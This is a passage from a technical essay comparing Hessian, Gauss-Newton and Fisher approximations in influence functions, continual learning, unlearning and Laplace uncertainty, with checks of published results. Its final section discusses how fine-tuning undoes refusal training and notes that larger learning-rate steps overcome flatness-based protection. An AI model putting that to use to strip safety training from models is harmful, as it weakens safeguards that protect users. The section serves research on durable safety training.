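These methods have to approximate $F$ heavily, using Kronecker-factored approximate curvature (K-FAC). On one example, the gradient for a layer's weights is the outer product of the layer's inputs and the gradient of the loss with respect to its outputs. K-FAC ignores the entries of $F$ that link different layers and treats the inputs and output gradients as independent, so each layer needs only two small matrices, one for the inputs and one for the output gradients. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, it stores two million numbers instead of a trillion. A corrected version, EK-FAC, keeps the eigenvectors of this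 approximation and re-estimates the eigenvalues.

Some conclusions about safety depend on influence scores. Grosse and colleagues found that the training examples with the most influence on role-playing behaviour mostly showed or described similar behaviour. They take this as a sign that the model imitates rather than plans.

In *Better Hessians Matter*, Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues (2025) tested each approximation on small networks that classify 8-by-8 images of digits. They retrained the networks about 5,000 times per setting on random halves of the data and measured how well influence scores ranked the actual effects. Ranking quality fell as they moved from $H$ to K-FAC. The table shows how much each step contributed to the total fall in a network with eight layers of 16 units.

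| Step | 10 epochs | 100 epochs | 1,000 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| $H$ to GGN | 72% | 19% | 5% |
| GGN to separate layers | 13% | 26% | 47% |
| Separate layers to EK-FAC | −2% | 30% | 9% |
| EK-FAC to K-FAC | 18% | 24% | 39% |

The text calls the 72% a drop in percentage points, but each column adds up to about 100, so these figures must be shares of the total.

Replacing $H$ with the GGN therefore did the most damage early in training, when output errors were large and so was the residual. At 10 epochs, the replacement accounted for only 3.5% of the error in the matrix, so a small share of the matrix error can cause most of the damage. However, the influence formula itself is hard to justify that far from a minimum. By 1,000 epochs the replacement hardly mattered, and the approximations that make K-FAC practical did most of the damage. These networks are tiny, and Hong and colleagues caution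 that the results may not transfer to transformers.

None of these steps involves $C$, but using $C$ in place of $H$ can distort influence in another way. Suppose a linear model with two weights is trained on squared error. Half of the examples depend only on the first weight and have errors of $\pm 0.1$, and the other half depend only on the second and have errors of $\pm 1$. If the output's gradient with respect to the relevant weight is always 1, then $H = \text{diag}(0.5, 0.5)$ and $C = \text{diag}(0.005, 0.5)$. With $H$, one example's influence on another in the same group has size 0.02 in the first group and 2 in the second. With $C$, it is 2 in both groups, because using $C$ divides each influence by the group's squared error and so removes the hundredfold difference.

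Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, compared methods based on $F$ and $C$ in GPT-2-style language models. They trained models on up to 5.6 billion tokens, with and without the sentences containing a particular grammatical construction or fact. When only the model trained on the full data had learned the construction or fact, they checked whether influence scores identified the removed sentences.

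K-FAC, which approximates $F$, did best on all four grammatical constructions. TrackStar, which uses $C$, did best on facts, and a method with no curvature correction did worst. In the best case, 86% of the ten highest-ranked sentences contained the construction, but the share for facts never exceeded 35%. A simple keyword search scored 100% on reflexive pronouns, beating every influence method.

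This is good evidence that some correction for curvature helps, but it does not isolate the effect of choosing $F$ or $C$. TrackStar also reduces the weight of directions common among the queries, while K-FAC imposes its own structure on each layer. All three methods rescale gradients to length 1, which removes differences in size like the one in the example above. Running K-FAC twice, once with sampled labels and once with the actual ones, would be a better test.

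### Protecting old skills

A network that learns a new task often forgets an old one. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which Kirkpatrick and others introduced in 2017, adds a penalty to the loss on the new task:

$$\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_{ii}\,(\theta_i - \hat\theta_i)^2$$

Here $\hat\theta$ contains the weights after the old task, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Moving the weights by $\delta$ raises the old loss by about $\frac{1}{2}\delta^\top H\delta$, so the penalty estimates that increase. EWC replaces $H$ with $F$ and then keeps only the diagonal.

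The original paper did not explain how to compute $F$. *Three scenarios for continual learning* (2019) reports that its authors used the true Fisher information, with labels from the model, but many later implementations use the training labels. In *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning*, van de Ven (2025) compared five ways to compute $F$. He split two image datasets into five tasks of two classes each and ran each method 30 times. The table gives the average final accuracy of each method at its best $\lambda$.

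| Matrix in the penalty | Split MNIST | Split CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| $F$, using every possible label | 99.12% | 84.91% |
| $F$, using every possible label for 500 images | 98.93% | 84.57% |
| $F$, using one sampled label per image | 99.12% | 83.77% |
| $C$ | 99.12% | 83.28% |
| Squared gradient of batches of 128 images | 99.11% | 83.38% |
| No penalty | 85.41% | 69.53% |

On CIFAR-10, every version of the penalty raised accuracy by about 14 points or more, while exact $F$ beat $C$ by only 1.6 points. The standard errors of the two results are 0.65 and 0.77, so the difference is about 1.6 times its standard error if the runs are independent. Van de Ven calls exact computation "substantially better", but this evidence is weaker than that wording implies.

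Sampling one label per image gave lower accuracy than using every label for just 500 images. The likely reason is that sampling, though unbiased, can be very noisy when a network is confident. If a network is 99.99% sure of each of 10,000 images, sampling picks an unlikely label about once, and that draw supplies nearly the whole estimate. Using every label includes the unlikely ones for every image, weighted by their probability. Exact computation on fewer images may therefore be a better use of the same compute.

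The versions also need very different penalty strengths. On MNIST, the batched version needed a $\lambda$ orders of magnitude larger than exact $F$ did. Near a minimum, the batched value is about 1/128 of $C$, as in Fisher SAM, and $C$ is itself smaller than $F$ on data the network has fitted. According to van de Ven, the popular libraries Avalanche and PyCIL use the batched version. Copying $\lambda$ from a paper with a different implementation may therefore make the penalty negligible or far too strong.

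*Fishers for Free?* found the same sensitivity when it replaced $C$ with Adam's running average of squared gradients. On CIFAR-100 split into ten tasks, accuracy was 76.0% with $C$, 75.3% with Adam's average after rescaling, and 61.5% without rescaling. The paper calls $C$ "the Fisher" in these experiments, so the result shows that Adam's average can replace $C$ but doesn't show that it can replace $F$.

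Recent papers still confuse the names. *A continually expandable foundation model for brain MRI* (2026) defines the Fisher information with labels from the data. *Continual Learning Mechanisms Compose for Long-Horizon Memorization* (2026) describes it as a measure of how strongly predictions depend on each weight, but computes it from the ordinary training loss of a language model. However, the latter paper rescales each task's matrix to a common average, which prevents a well-fitted task from losing protection just because its gradients are small.

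The confusion can also affect how researchers explain EWC's failures. Liu and Chang (2026), in *Elastic Weight Consolidation Done Right for Continual Learning*, blame the Fisher information for giving important weights almost no protection once a network is confident. But their formula takes labels from the data, so the matrix they use is $C$, not $F$. Using $F$ would reduce the problem but not remove it, because $F$ also shrinks as confidence grows, though more slowly.

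The proposed remedy reverses the sign of the network's outputs before the softmax when computing importance. In the one-weight logistic model, this gives an importance of $p^2$, or 0.98 at 99% confidence. This value approaches 1 as the curvature of the loss approaches zero, so it estimates neither $F$ nor $H$. With one output, it is close to the GGN for squared error, which measures how sensitive the output is to the weights, regardless of confidence.

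In Liu and Chang's tests, the remedy works much better than standard EWC. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, where the model learned 50 classes first and then ten more groups of five, final accuracy rose from 5.8% to 58.9%. But they built their experiments on PyCIL, so the baseline probably used squared minibatch gradients. They also didn't test a version of EWC with labels from the model, so we can't tell how much of the gain would come from computing $F$ correctly.

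Dropping the off-diagonal entries may matter more than the labels. In an experiment in *Continual Learning through Control Minimization* (2026), the diagonal of the Fisher matrix had an overlap of 0.09 with the full matrix, where 1 is a perfect match. This overlap equals the diagonal's Frobenius norm divided by the full matrix's, so the diagonal contained less than 1% of the squared norm. EWC's diagonal penalty reduced forgetting, but a penalty with the full matrix reduced it further.

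### Removing selected data

Unlearning is meant to make a model behave as if it had never been trained on certain data. In *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Net*, Golatkar, Achille and Soatto (2019) require that even someone who can inspect the weights be unable to tell the altered model from one trained without the data.

If the loss is quadratic and training has converged, one Newton step achieves this:

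$$\theta \;\longrightarrow\; \theta - H_r^{-1}\,\nabla L_r(\theta)$$

where $L_r$ is the loss on the data to keep and $H_r$ is its Hessian. Real networks are not quadratic, so some difference $d$ remains between the altered weights and those that retraining would have produced. Golatkar and colleagues therefore add noise to hide it. With noise of covariance $\Sigma$, the remaining information is at most $\frac{1}{2}d^\top\Sigma^{-1}d$ on average, while the loss on the data to keep rises by about $\frac{1}{2}\text{tr}(H_r\Sigma)$. If $d$ is equally large in all directions, the best compromise is a covariance proportional to $H_r^{-1/2}$, which puts more noise in flat directions.

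The method replaces $H_r$ with the Fisher information on the retained data, so the source of the labels affects which skills survive. Suppose one weight supports predictions made with 90% confidence and another supports predictions made with 99%, all of them correct. In the logistic model, $F$ is 0.09 for the first weight and 0.0099 for the second, so the second receives three times as much noise variance as the first. With $C$, the values are 0.01 and 0.0001 and the ratio rises to ten, so using $C$ would do more damage to what the network has learned best.

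*Obliviate*, the 2026 method for recommender systems, estimates curvature from the square root of Adam's running average of squared gradients, which are computed with the training labels. If gradient noise is proportional to curvature, a Newton step with this estimate would move a weight with curvature 100 ten times too far relative to one with curvature 1. A useful test would apply the same removal procedure with $H$, $F$, $C$ and Adam's average, and compare each result with a model retrained without the removed data.

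### Estimating uncertainty

A Laplace approximation turns one trained network into a range of plausible ones. It places a Gaussian distribution over the weights, centred on their trained values, with covariance $(NH + \alpha I)^{-1}$, where $\alpha$ sets how strongly the prior favours small weights. If networks drawn from this distribution disagree about an input, the prediction for that input is uncertain.

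In practice, researchers usually replace $H$ with the GGN because the GGN has no negative eigenvalues. Sampling weights from the resulting Gaussian and using them in the original network works badly, since many of the sampled networks don't fit the training data. Replacing the network with its linear approximation around the trained weights makes predictions much better. *Reparameterization invariance in approximate Bayesian inference* (Roy, Miani et al., 2024) explains why this second approximation helps in terms of the directions in weight space that leave the network's function unchanged.

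In the two-weight network, the output at $(1, 1)$ is 1, and the GGN is zero along the direction $(1, -1)$. More data does not reduce the variance in that direction, so with $\alpha = 1$ it stays at 1. The weights that compute the same function lie on the curve $w_1w_2 = 1$, but the Gaussian spreads along a straight line that leaves the curve. At $(1+t, 1-t)$ the output is $1 - t^2$, and averaging over the Gaussian gives about 0.5 instead of 1. At the equivalent point $(10, 0.1)$, the average is about 0.99. The approximation therefore assigns very different uncertainty to the same function.

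The linearized network has the same output everywhere on that straight line, so moving along it does no harm. With 100 examples, the variance of its output is also almost the same at both points, about 0.01. Roy and colleagues show that linearization gives invariance for very small changes of this kind. They also propose a method that takes many small random steps and recomputes the GGN at each one, so the samples can follow the curved set.

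| Method | MNIST accuracy | Fashion-MNIST accuracy | CIFAR-10 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian with original network | 14.6% | 9.8% | 71.7% |
| Gaussian with linearized network | 92.6% | 86.2% | 86.3% |
| Many small steps with original network | 98.7% | 90.6% | 90.5% |

The first two rows use the same matrix and differ only in how they make predictions, so comparing them gives strong evidence for linearization but doesn't show whether the GGN is better or worse than $H$. The GGN is the Hessian of the linearized network, so using it with the original network combines the curvature of one model with the predictions of another.

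Large networks need diagonal or layer-by-layer approximations of the GGN, and Roy and colleagues point out that these approximations break the invariance.

### Flatness and lasting safety training

Fine-tuning can train a model to refuse harmful requests, but later fine-tuning can undo this. Flatness might explain why some safety training lasts longer. When later training moves the weights, the loss on the safety task increases by about the amount that elastic weight consolidation (EWC) tries to limit, and this increase is small if the curvature is low.

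The direction of a step matters as much as the amount of curvature. In the earlier example of a loss with one steep direction and 999 flat ones, a step along the steep direction raises the loss a thousand times as much as an average random step of the same length. A low trace therefore offers little protection if later training moves the parameters along the steep directions.

Rescaling affects this argument differently from the one about generalization, because two rescaled versions of a network make the same predictions but can respond differently to further training. Suppose the two-weight network's output of 1 represents the safe behaviour, and later training pushes the output towards another value. One small step of gradient descent changes the output in proportion to $w_1^2 + w_2^2$, which equals the trace of $H$ here. The sharp version at $(10, 0.1)$ therefore loses the behaviour 50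 times as fast as the flat one at $(1, 1)$. If each weight instead moves by a fixed amount, roughly as with Adam, the sharp version loses it only five times as fast.

So a measure of durability does not have to be invariant to rescaling, but it does have to suit the optimizer used in later training. Someone who wants to remove the behaviour can also overcome the protection easily by taking larger steps, because the flat version stays stable at learning rates up to 1, compared with 0.02 for the sharp one.

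A correlation between flatness and durability could also come from confidence. A model that refuses more confidently looks flatter under cross-entropy, and its refusals may last longer because they start further from the point where the model would comply. To test this, researchers could rescale the layers of one safety-trained model to make a flat and a sharp version with identical outputs, then fine-tune both with the same data and optimizer. If the sharp version loses its refusals sooner, the cause cannot be confidence or any other difference in initial behaviour. Repeating the test with a learning rate tuned separately for each version would show whether larger steps can overcome any protection that flatness gives.
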